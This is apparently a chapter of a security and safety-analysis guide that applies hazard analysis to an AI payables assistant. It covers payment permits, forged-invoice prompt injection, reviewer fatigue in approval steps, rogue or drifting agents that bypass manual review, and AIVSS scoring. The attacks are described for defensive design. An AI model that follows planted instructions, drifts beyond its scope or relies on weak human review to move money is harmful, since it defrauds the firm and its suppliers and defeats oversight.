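Hardy favoured capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would have held one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have supplied another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file would have had no capability to supply. In the payables firm, the design could work as follows:

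1. A manager approves an invoice in the payment software, which checks the manager's limit.
2. The payment software creates a permit for one payment, with the verified account, the amount and an expiry date already fixed.
3. The assistant calls schedule_payment with the permit and a date. The call has no field for an account number or an amount.
4. The payment software schedules the payment on the permit's terms and cancels the permit.

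In this design, a forged invoice or a false note can't change which account is paid, and a second payment for the same invoice fails because the permit no longer exists. A thief with the service account's key could pay only approved invoices, and only to the suppliers' verified accounts. The assistant could still leave a permit unused until the invoice was overdue (H4), and a mistyped account number in the verified record would lead to H1.

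If a run holds several permits, an email could still influence which ones the assistant uses, so that one supplier is paid early and another waits. Information-flow control addresses this kind of influence by labelling data and restricting where labelled data can go. A confidentiality rule might keep contract prices out of emails to strangers, while an integrity rule might prevent text from an unknown sender from determining a payment. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities and access control are fundamentally different in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They also gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks for programming languages and described how it relates to information-flow integrity.

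Applying integrity rules to an agent is difficult because everything it reads goes into one input. Once the assistant reads one outside email, a strict rule would treat the whole run as untrusted and block all payments, even though invoices normally arrive by email. Doshi and colleagues describe research on ways around this problem. Some systems track which parts of the input influenced a tool call. Others replace values with placeholders, so the model can pass on an account number without seeing or changing it.

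| Design | Reported result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, in Hardy's operating system | Usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, with excellent performance | Systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both |
| One repository per session, from Invariant Labs | A rule against moving from the public repository to a private one, as the demonstrated attack did | No legitimate work across repositories in one session |
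| Information-flow and ordering rules, from Doshi and colleagues | No leaks in the sequences of calls that a formal analysis explored | Labels for tools and data, and less autonomy for the agent |

Hardy's warning about mixed systems applies to the payables firm. If the payment software accepts permits but still accepts ordinary calls from the service account, an attacker will use the ordinary calls.

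The evidence for all three designs is limited. Hardy and Invariant Labs each describe a product their own company sold, and Doshi and colleagues tested only a formal model. None measured how much useful work an agent still completes under the restrictions. The firm can estimate this by replaying a month of its own runs and counting the legitimate calls that the new rules would refuse.

### Do tight limits defeat the purpose of an agent?

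An agent is useful because it can choose steps that nobody planned. If a firm has to decide in advance what every run may do, critics can reasonably ask why it doesn't write an ordinary program instead. Some security researchers partly share this concern. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but warns that fixed token permissions often restrict what the agent can do. Invariant Labs has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative that adapts the limits while the agent runs.

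The objection has little force for the payables assistant. The work that needs a language model is mostly reading: finding the right contract, matching an invoice to an order, noticing an incomplete delivery and wording a question to the supplier. The permits allow all of this. They fix the account and the amount, which the firm has already decided and doesn't want a model to reconsider.

A refused call also doesn't have to end the run, because the payment software can send the request to someone with enough authority. If 4 of the assistant's 40 daily payments exceed the requester's limit and a manager needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take 12 minutes a day. Confirming all 40 would take two hours, and the manager would probably soon start approving them without reading them. Doshi and colleagues similarly argue for asking users only when a decision could lead to a loss, because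 frequent requests cause people to approve out of habit.

The objection is much stronger for a general assistant, whose user may not know at the start what the task will require. A developer can't copy a fix from one repository to five others in a single session under Invariant Labs' rule. Relaxing the rule would be reasonable if all six repositories were public, since the agent could then disclose only what anyone can already read. If one were private, the developer could approve it by name for a single session, and the agent would still have no access to any other private repository.

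## Entries that work through people and other agents

Permits and payment limits protect only payments made through the payment software. Staff can also move money themselves, and they often rely on what the assistant tells them. In STPA, people and other agents are controllers too, and their process models can be wrong. Several catalogue entries describe cases where one of these other controllers gives the harmful command.

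### The invoice fraud scenario

OWASP's invoice fraud scenario for T15, human manipulation, ends with a user paying an attacker because a business assistant displayed false bank details.

Suppose the payables firm receives a genuine invoice for 35,000 euros. This is above the service account's limit, so an employee has to pay it through the bank's website.

1. A forged email in the payables mailbox gives a false account number for the supplier.
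2. The employee asks the assistant for the supplier's bank details.
3. The assistant calls read_mail and search_files, and answers with the number from the email.
4. The employee's process model now contains the false number.
5. The employee transfers 35,000 euros to the fraudster (L1), and the supplier is still waiting for its money (L4).

The assistant only read data and never called update_vendor or schedule_payment. The grid of tool calls lists no unsafe actions for reading, so an analysis limited to tool calls would miss this loss. The unsafe action is the employee's transfer, as in the crosswalk's row for T15.

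In the firm's earlier analysis, the control structure gives staff no command for making a transfer, and H1 covers only payments on the schedule, which leaves out manual transfers. The firm should add the command and extend H1 to any payment that is ready to send.

A false answer does more lasting damage when the employee is verifying bank details, because most of the firm's other controls rely on the verified record. If the employee asks the assistant for the supplier's phone number and that number also comes from the forged email, the fraudster will answer the call and confirm the false account. Every later check against the verified record will then pass. Staff therefore need to open a source that incoming email can't affect, such as the signed contract, and take the phone number from it themselves.

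OWASP's countermeasures for T15 include monitoring the agent, restricting its tools and using another model to filter manipulated answers. None of these gives the employee a second source for the account number. The payment software could provide one by displaying the verified account on its own screen.

### Misplaced trust and overload

ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation, overlaps with T15 but emphasizes approvals more. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe confident, polished explanations that misled operators into approving harmful actions. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* also includes attempts to extract sensitive information from users.

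T10 concerns reviewers who face too many requests, or requests that are too complex. The information they see may be correct, but they don't have time to take it in. More time would help with T10, but it would do little for T15 or ASI09 if the reviewer spent it rereading a false explanation.

OWASP's short description of T10 applies to any system with human oversight, while the longer one mentions only multi-agent systems. An analyst studying a single-agent system should cite the short one. In one T10 scenario, an attacker introduces inconsistencies until reviewers lose trust in the system. Payables staff who lost trust this way might refuse genuine payments, making them late (H4). The crosswalk lists only L1 for T10, so it needs another row for L4.

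OWASP also recommends AI-written summaries to help reviewers decide faster. If the payables assistant writes the summary, a forged email that misled the assistant can mislead the reviewer too. The account number and amount in an approval request should come from the payment software.

### The time an approval step needs

Suppose the firm asks one clerk to approve every tool call, and there are 300 a day. At 20 seconds each, this takes 100 minutes. If the number grows to 3,000 a day, approving them takes 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours.

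In an eight-hour day without breaks, the clerk could review 1,440 requests at that speed. The other 1,560 would wait, and some invoices would fall due before the clerk reached them (H4). To finish all 3,000, the clerk would need to spend less than 10 seconds on each. The control might be listed in the hazard log as "human approval" in all of these cases, although it would be much weaker at 3,000 requests than at 300.

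*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had to approve every action took an average of 142 seconds to make 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. They approved 40.3% of the requests that went beyond what the user had asked for.

### How people review agents' requests

Yan's 113 participants had no professional software background, so they are more like payables staff than the developers in most other studies are. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions exceeded the assigned task.

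| Arrangement | Overreach requests that participants approved |
|---|---|
| The participant decides on every action | 40.3% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the participant | 46.1% |
| The participant sets standing rules in advance | 66.8% of those that reached the participant |

In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. A check that detects a problem but only refers it to a person therefore can't stop an action that the person approves. In the third arrangement, participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Some of the overreach was mild. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport and 21% approved a public post about the user's travels.

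Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with a more obvious danger. One permission request in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

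Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default in its coding agent. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so staff who guard their employer's money might do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The figures also show that a second check can add little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. An analyst who multiplies the miss rates of two controls assumes that they fail independently, and needs evidence for that.

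A reviewer's confidence isn't good evidence either. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible checks didn't catch. Of 71 such defects, 43 remained at the end, and in 34 of those cases the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They resolved half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that extra care after a failure may not last long.

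Surveys and records of everyday work point the same way:

- Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 70% among all developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who didn't, so awareness training alone is weak evidence of careful approval.
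- Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that 47.7% of the practitioners they surveyed said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.
- Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code written by agents. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Better code could explain some of the rise, but Yu and colleagues consider habit under a growing workload the best fit.

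The design of the approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approval prompts often show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. Wu and colleagues found that developers who compared the old and new versions of code were less likely to approve several risky actions without close review. This is only a correlation, but it supports showing a payables clerk the verified account next to the requested one.

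### Evidence that an approval step works

The hazard log should list human approval as a control like any other and include a record of how well it works. The payables firm could log the number of requests per reviewer, the time spent on each request, and the source of the facts shown to the reviewer.

The firm could also measure detection directly by adding test requests with wrong account numbers, which the payment software would never execute. If the clerk refuses 18 of 20, the measured detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. The firm should spread the tests over the day, because results from the first half-hour might not hold after 200 requests. It should also count the genuine payments that the clerk refuses, since a clerk who refused every request would pass the test but delay every supplier's payment.

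Asking people for approval less often, for example only for payments above the requester's limit, would probably help. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans their coding agent presented but only 3% of individual permission requests, although plans may give people more to disagree with.

### Adding a second agent

Suppose the firm now splits the assistant into two agents. An invoice agent reads emails and contracts, then sends payment requests to a payment agent, which calls schedule_payment. Both can call update_vendor, which the payment agent needs to correct a supplier's record when the bank returns a payment. Each agent keeps its own notes.

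Splitting the work between an invoice agent and a payment agent means the payment agent never reads outside email, so a forged invoice can't reach it directly. But the invoice agent can pass on the forged invoice's contents, and the payment agent may trust them because they come from inside the firm.

The analyst must now reopen the entries on multi-agent systems (T12 to T14), which didn't apply to a single assistant. Several other entries also become more important.

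| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| T12 agent communication poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents |
| T13 rogue agents | A malicious or compromised agent acts within the system |
| T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits the way agents delegate work and trust each other |
| T16 protocol abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in the protocols that connect agents and tools, such as a weak consent step |
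| ASI07 insecure inter-agent communication | Weak authentication or integrity checks let an attacker forge or alter messages |
| ASI08 cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents, tools and workflows |
| ASI10 rogue agents | An agent drifts or an attacker compromises it, and it acts beyond its intended scope |

T13 and ASI10 share a name but differ in scope. Microsoft's definition of ASI10 includes drift, which can occur without an attacker, while OWASP limits T13 to malicious or compromised agents.

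In the control structure, a message between agents can be both a command and feedback. For example, "Pay this invoice to account C, which staff have verified" contains an order and a claim. The analyst should draw these as two arrows, because the order may be legitimate even if the claim is false.

### Three patterns and their unsafe actions

| Pattern | Unsafe action | Hazard | Closest entries |
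|---|---|---|---|
| The payment agent accepts a false message as feedback | The payment agent calls schedule_payment with an account number that differs from the one staff most recently verified | H1 | T12, T16, ASI07 |
| Two controllers give conflicting commands | The payment agent calls update_vendor with a supplier's old account after staff have verified a new one | H3 | T13, ASI10 |
| Each agent leaves a check to the other | The payment agent calls schedule_payment before anyone has compared the amount with the approved invoice | H5 | T14, ASI08 |

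For the first pattern, OWASP recommends authenticating and encrypting messages between agents. This helps if an outsider forges a message, but not if the invoice agent has read a forged email and passes on the false account number, because that message does come from the invoice agent. Payment permits would help in both cases, because the message would then contain no account number or amount.

The second pattern can occur when both agents work as intended. Suppose staff verify a supplier's new account, and the invoice agent updates the record. The bank returns the first payment to that account because of a misspelt name. The payment agent has a note that the last successful payment went to the old account, so it changes the record back. The catalogue entries cover such a conflict only if one agent is malicious, compromised or drifting, so the crosswalk needs a "no entry" row for conflicts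 between agents that are working as intended. The remedy is to let only one controller change each kind of record.

The third pattern appears in OWASP's scenarios for both T13 and T14. In one, a fraudulent transaction passes through several agents with limited privileges, and their partial approvals together bypass manual review. In another, a request moves back and forth between agents until the system grants more access, treating the request as already validated by an earlier agent. In the payables firm, the invoice agent might leave the payment agent to check the amount, while the payment agent treats every incoming request as already checked. The firm can prevent this by naming one controller for each check and having the payment software refuse any payment that has no record of the check.

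### How one error spreads

A cascading failure can start with a small mistake. Suppose an invoice shows "150,00" euros, with a comma before the cents, and the invoice agent reads this as 15,000. The payment agent accepts the amount because it is under the 20,000 euro limit. The clerk's approval screen also takes its figure from the invoice agent, so the clerk approves 15,000 euros. The payment software then checks the payment against the approval, and the two match.

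Two agents, a clerk and the payment software all accepted the same amount, but only the invoice agent looked at the invoice. If two of the firm's 40 daily payments have this format and nobody notices until the monthly total arrives, about 40 payments could be wrong. Staff could stop the error from spreading by entering the approved amount from the invoice itself.

OWASP recommends requiring several agents to agree before critical actions. This helps less when the agents share sources of error. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and fail independently, 1% of errors get past both. But if both use the same false figure, they may miss the same errors, and up to 10% get through. In a similar OWASP example, one agent misreads a suspicious transaction as legitimate, and later agents validate the mistake and act on it.

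OWASP describes this kind of spread through scenarios and gives no rates. The *MemoryDojo* experiments measured how false entries multiply within one agent's memory, but those rates may not apply to messages between agents. The payables firm can measure the spread in a copy of its own system that has no connection to the bank. Testers would put one wrong account number into a message from the invoice agent, then record which agents repeat it, which tool calls use it and which check stops it. They should repeat the test with a wrong amount, because a check that compares account numbers would not catch that error.

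## Rating severity by what a tool can reach and what can be undone

An analyst can rate the severity of a catalogue entry only after linking it to an unsafe action in a particular system, because severity is a property of the resulting loss. For example, memory poisoning (T1) through an email could leave the payables assistant with a note to greet every supplier as "dear friend", which would cause mild embarrassment. The same kind of email could instead leave a note that gives a fraudster's account number as a supplier's, which could cost the firm hundreds of thousands of euros.

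*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) likewise warns against reading codes from OWASP's Top 10 as severity scores. It uses them as a search index for 451 incidents, 350 of which have more than one code.

### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates a flaw in an agent from 0 to 10. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The assessor starts with a base score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws, and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

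uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of the scores for ten characteristics of the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the firm has validated. Scores from 4.0 count as Medium, from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical.

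In one of OWASP's worked examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the document store of a public relations agent. The base score is 5.8, the factor sum is 7.5, a demonstration exists and there are no controls:

(10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06

5.8 + 3.06 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9 (High)

OWASP gives this agent a full point for self-modification because its stored knowledge changes, but the scoring rubric reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools, control flow or code. With a score of zero for self-modification, the result is 8.4, which is still High.

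The payables assistant, as a single agent with six tools, might score as follows.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Payables assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Has broad, high-authority tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Plain-language input drives tool calls | 1.0 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 0.5 |
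| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak guards | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory lasts across sessions | 1.0 |
| Identity | Changes roles or permissions while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination | 0 |
| Self-modification | Alters its own tools, control flow or code | 0 |
| Factor sum | | 5.0 |

A reasonable base score for the note with the false account number is 8.3. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, gives that score to a similar attack, in which planted text changes a payment order before the user signs it. The base score for the note about greetings is roughly 5.3, which OWASP uses for a flaw whose only direct effect is a small loss of integrity. With the same factor sum and a multiplier of 0.97, the false account number scores 9.1 (Critical) and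 the greeting 7.6 (High).

Few finance directors would call an odd greeting a high-severity problem. The formula produces this result because the uplift is largest where the base score is lowest. Without mitigation, the AIVSS score is a weighted average of the base score and 10:

AIVSS = (1 − k) × base score + k × 10, where k = (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

For the payables assistant, k is 0.485, so a gap of 3.0 between two base scores shrinks to about 1.5. A factor sum of 7.5 raises even a base score of zero to 7.3, which is rated High, and seven of OWASP's ten worked examples have a factor sum at least that large. The scores are therefore more useful for identifying agents that deserve attention than for separating an agent's serious flaws from its trivial ones.

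OWASP tells assessors not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. But seven of its ten examples are Critical and the other three are High, so the severity bands don't separate them much.

### How much the score depends on its weights

OWASP's earlier formula averaged the base score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. *Beyond the Mandate* applied it to 48 threats, and only eight reached High. The table applies both formulas to inputs from that analysis. The conversion is approximate because version 0.8 changed some of the ten factors.

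| Threat | Base score | Factor sum | Earlier formula | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text changes a payment order | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| One agent reuses a payment authorisation | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Several agents reuse it at once | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |

All three threats are now rated Critical, although the attacks have not changed. Planted text, which ranked clearly first under the earlier formula, now scores slightly below reuse by several agents before rounding.

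The scores for OWASP's own examples also changed, ranging from 3.0 to 8.7 under the earlier formula and from 7.1 to 10.0 under version 0.8. A compromised software library rose from 5.0 (eighth place) to 9.7 (joint third), although its base score stayed at 9.3. Most of that increase comes from the new formula, which would give 9.4 even with the earlier factor sum of 1.0. Raising the factor sum to 6.5 adds only 0.3.

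The mitigation factor affects the score more than any single characteristic of the agent. Strong mitigation multiplies the whole score by 0.67, so no finding with strong mitigation can exceed 6.7, however much money is at stake. The score for the false account number would fall from 9.1 to 6.1. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional until organisations report how well their controls work. A hazard log that includes an AIVSS score should therefore give the version, the base score, the factor sum and both multipliers, so that a reviewer can recalculate it.

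### CVSS and safety ratings

NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS measures severity, not risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the official specification, defines the base score as covering qualities that stay the same over time and across users' environments. That suits the payables assistant less well than a flaw in a program that thousands of firms run, because the harm the assistant could do depends on this firm's limits, suppliers and bank. CVSS also has a separate group of environmental metrics for adjusting a score to one organisation.

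CVSS can also miss dangers in instructions. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. One skill that exposed data scored only 1.84 on CVSS, but the assessment still marked it as suspicious because its instructions could let data leak.

Version 4.0 of CVSS includes an optional recovery metric, whose values are automatic, user and irrecoverable according to Rapid7 (2023). OWASP's earlier AIVSS document suggests using it to rate how hard it is to clean a poisoned memory or undo a chain of actions, but the metric doesn't change the numerical score. Two flaws can therefore have the same CVSS score even when staff can reverse the effects of one in a minute and the other's effects are permanent.

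Severity ratings also depend on the scale used. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats to language-model systems with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's older Risk Rating method. The OWASP method usually gave the higher severity and rated six threats as critical, while CVSS rated none as critical.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates hazards by combining the severity of possible injuries, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm). In the payables firm, severity would be the money lost, exposure would be how often the assistant handles a given supplier's invoices, and controllability would be the chance that staff cancel a wrong payment in time. Low exposure is a poor reason to lower a rating when an attacker can create the dangerous situation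 on purpose by sending an invoice.

| Rating | What it measures | Where double weighting can occur |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | The technical severity of a flaw, for any user | Little by itself, but other scores build on it |
| AIVSS | The same flaw, increased for the agent's capabilities and reduced for controls | Tool reach raises both the base score and the Tools factor; human approval lowers both Autonomy and the mitigation factor |
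| ISO 26262 | Possible injury, exposure and controllability | Controllability overlaps with any separate rating for reversibility |

Double weighting has little effect in the payables example. If the firm introduced strong, validated human approval and counted it only as mitigation, the false account number would score 6.1. Counting it under Autonomy as well would lower the score to 6.0. The overlap in tool reach is harder to measure, because OWASP tells assessors to base the CVSS impact on every system the agent can reach through its tools.

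### A scale for reach

The payables firm can also rate its tools directly, by how much each one can affect and how far anyone can undo it. An analyst can work out a tool's reach in three steps:

1. Write down the most that one call can affect, in records, euros, systems and people. Include other software that acts on the result automatically.
2. Estimate how many calls the agent can make before a limit or a person stops it. Speed enters the rating here.
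3. Multiply the records, euros and people by that number, apply any cap that software enforces outside the model, and use the highest level in any column.

| Level | Records | Money | Systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None | None |
| 1 | Up to 10 | Up to 20,000 euros | One | Up to 10 |
| 2 | Up to 100 | Up to 1 million euros | Two | Up to 100 |
| 3 | More than 100 | More than 1 million euros | Three or more | More than 100 |

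Each firm has to set its own thresholds, since a loss of 20,000 euros would ruin some firms and barely affect others.

If the assistant can make one call every three seconds and staff check its work once an hour, it could make 1,200 calls before anyone noticed a problem. At 20,000 euros each, 1,200 payments would total 24 million euros, provided the firm's bank account holds that much. A mail server that lets the assistant send only 20 messages an hour to outside addresses would reduce the reach of send_email, however the model behaves.

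### A scale for reversibility

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software undoes the effect automatically, or there is nothing to undo | The payment software discards a half-finished entry |
| 1 | People can undo it with some effort, before a deadline | Staff cancel a payment before the bank sends it |
| 2 | Nobody can undo it, but someone can compensate for it | An overpaid supplier deducts the excess from its next invoice |
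| 3 | Nobody can undo it or fully compensate for it | A stranger has read a confidential contract |

Level 1 applies only if there is enough time:

time to notice + time to undo < time until the deadline

High reach can make an effect irreversible even when each part of it is easy to undo. Suppose staff discover 1,200 wrong payments that the bank will send in three working days. If cancelling each one takes two minutes, one clerk needs 40 hours to cancel them all but has only 24 working hours. The clerk can cancel 720 payments, and the bank sends the other 480. A command that cancels many payments at once would solve this.

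Restoring a record doesn't undo actions already taken based on it. Suppose the assistant puts a fraudster's account number into a supplier's record on Monday, the payment software sends money to that account on Tuesday, and staff restore the old number on Wednesday. The record is correct again, but the money is gone and the supplier still hasn't been paid.

Restoring a backup can also do new damage. If staff reload Monday morning's backup of all 1,200 records, they erase any correct changes that colleagues made on Monday and Tuesday. Staff should restore only the records the assistant changed, after checking whether anyone has edited them since.

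### Research on undoing agents' actions

In classical planning, which is older than language-model agents, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. *POLAR* (2026) follows this idea into recent systems that treat an agent's work like a database transaction. One, SagaLLM, prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order after a failure. Another, STRATUS, has an undo agent that keeps a list of the actions taken.

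Systems for undoing an agent's actions work best inside the firm's own software. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough information before every destructive action to reverse it, but acknowledges that sent emails and calls to other companies' services may still be impossible to reverse. It recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. *NaSh* (2025) suggests that providers of outside services offer an undo command with each operation and state its deadline and limits. For instance, a cloud provider might let a customer undo an action without refunding the payment.

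*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 real tools into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change something, it classes 115 (57%) as irreversible. An action counts as restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent or user already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

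Waghmare and Sufi class recovery that needs human help as harder than recovery by compensation, while the firm's payables scale ranks compensation as harder. A cancellation that only staff can make is level 1 on the firm's scale but "hard to recover" for Waghmare and Sufi, who aim to decide when an agent may act alone. An analyst who borrows their labels should check which meaning the hazard log uses.

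Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery. When someone had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later work and removed the agent's edit when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row someone had added since.

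The classes are less certain than the experiments. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system. The reviewer agreed with the original class for 75, chose a higher one for 67 and chose a lower one for six. Many of the disagreements came from assumptions about who might have seen a change or who could reverse it. The payables firm should therefore write down its reason for each level, including who can undo the effect and by when.

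### The six payables tools

These ratings assume the single assistant, without payment permits or a check of account numbers, and with a command that lets staff delete notes.

| Tool | Reach within an hour | Reach level | What people can undo | Reversibility level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_mail | Nothing outside the run | 0 | Nothing to undo | 0 |
| search_files | Nothing outside the run | 0 | Nothing to undo | 0 |
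| update_vendor | All 1,200 supplier records | 3 | Staff can restore a record before a payment uses it | 1 |
| schedule_payment | 1,200 payments, up to 24 million euros | 3 | Staff can cancel a payment before the bank sends it | 1 |
| send_email | 20 messages to people outside the firm | 2 | Nobody can make a recipient forget a message | 3 |
| write_memory | 1,200 notes, enough for one about every supplier | 3 | Staff can delete a note before a run acts on it | 1 |

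Among the four tools that change something, send_email has the lowest reach but is the hardest to undo. The firm could combine the levels into one number, but the order would then depend on the weights. If reach has weight w and reversibility has weight 1 − w, the scores are:

send_email: 2w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − w

schedule_payment: 3w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 2w

Email ranks first until w reaches two-thirds, where the scores are equal, and payments rank first above that. No evidence favours a weight of 0.6 over 0.7, so the firm should keep the two levels separate. If staff usually notice wrong payments only after the bank has sent them, schedule_payment moves to level 3 for reversibility and ranks above email at any weight greater than zero.

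Separate levels are also more useful for choosing controls. A control on email has to work before the message is sent, because it can't be recalled afterwards. For payments, supplier records and notes, the firm can also rely on correcting errors later, as long as staff can find and fix them before the deadline.

### Combining tools raises the rating

The table rates each tool alone, but an agent that calls search_files and then send_email can send out any contract in the firm's files. If each of the 20 messages contains six contracts, 120 contracts leave the firm in an hour. The combination rates level 3 for both reach and reversibility, although neither tool rates level 3 for both on its own.

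An analyst should rate a dangerous combination of tools as if it were a single tool. Taking the higher level of the two tools would have given a reach of 2, which is too low. *NaSh* proposes using the earliest deadline for undoing any call in a chain. If staff have 30 days to restore a supplier's record but only three to cancel a payment, a false record followed by a payment has a three-day deadline.

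Waghmare and Sufi built a similar rule into software. Once an agent has read data, the software treats any later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to records of 2,158 earlier test runs. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and their rule would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule requiring approval for every call that changes something would have caught 18.

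The extra protection would have raised the number of approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs from 1,895 to 1,904. All 11 additional catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out. The payables assistant has no web tool, so it might benefit less. The runs were also recordings of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the attackers could not adapt to the new rule.

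### Likelihood when attackers adapt

The firm can estimate how often ordinary mistakes happen. It makes 40 payments a day, or about 10,000 a year. If staff found six mistyped account numbers last year, six is a sensible estimate for next year, unless the work changes.

Attacks are harder to predict. Even if attackers never changed their behaviour, a year without a successful fraud would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of up to three a year. A newly published technique or a higher payment limit could also change the rate within days.

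Hijacking rates from tests don't solve this problem, because attackers can switch to another method. Suppose fraudsters send the firm 100 forged invoices and 10 forged requests to change bank details in a year, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. That averages 1.1 successes a year. Blocking every forged invoice reduces the average to 0.1 only if the fraudsters don't switch. If they make all 110 attempts by requesting changes to bank details, the average is still 1.1.

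AIVSS includes likelihood through the threat multiplier. OWASP sets it at 0.97 for a working demonstration, almost the same as for active attacks, because prompt injections need little technical work and attackers can use AI to turn a description into an exploit. That value is sensible, but the 0.50 for theoretical flaws is harder to defend for an agent that moves money. It would lower the score for the false account number from 9.1 (Critical) to 8.7 (High) only because nobody has published a demonstration.

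Incident counts are useful but incomplete, because they over-represent attacks that victims notice and are willing to report. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports that OWASP based a quarter of its 2026 ranking of language-model risks on 6,639 recorded incidents and the rest on practitioners' judgement. Weighting the two differently could change the ranking.

### Rating by consequence alone

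Some analysts would leave likelihood out of the rating. An attacker looks for the weakest route to a valuable target, so a low estimate can become wrong because the firm relied on it. Consequences are easier to establish, since the firm can check the payment limit, the number of suppliers and the bank's deadlines. Changing the model can greatly alter hijacking rates, but the consequences stay the same. STPA similarly includes an unsafe action whether or not anyone has seen it happen.

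The main argument against this approach is that it gives too many problems the same rating. Three of the payables tools are rated level 3 for reach, and nearly every way of misusing them could lead to a large loss. Staff who had to approve all of these calls would soon stop reading them carefully. The approach also ignores good evidence about likelihood. Six mistyped account numbers a year, at an average of 2,000 euros each, put 12,000 euros at risk, but a rating based only on the worst case doesn't distinguish them from an error that has never happened.

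The firm should decide which unsafe actions need a control based on their consequences, and can use likelihood to help decide which to deal with first. It can estimate the likelihood of mistakes from its own counts. For attacks, it can give priority to techniques that criminals already use, as long as every irreversible action has a control. Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's language-model ranking, recommends human approval for anything hard to reverse. For the payables assistant, the first priority is therefore emails containing contract text, followed by payments that the bank will send before staff next check the schedule.

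## Untraceable actions, closing hazards and analysing incidents

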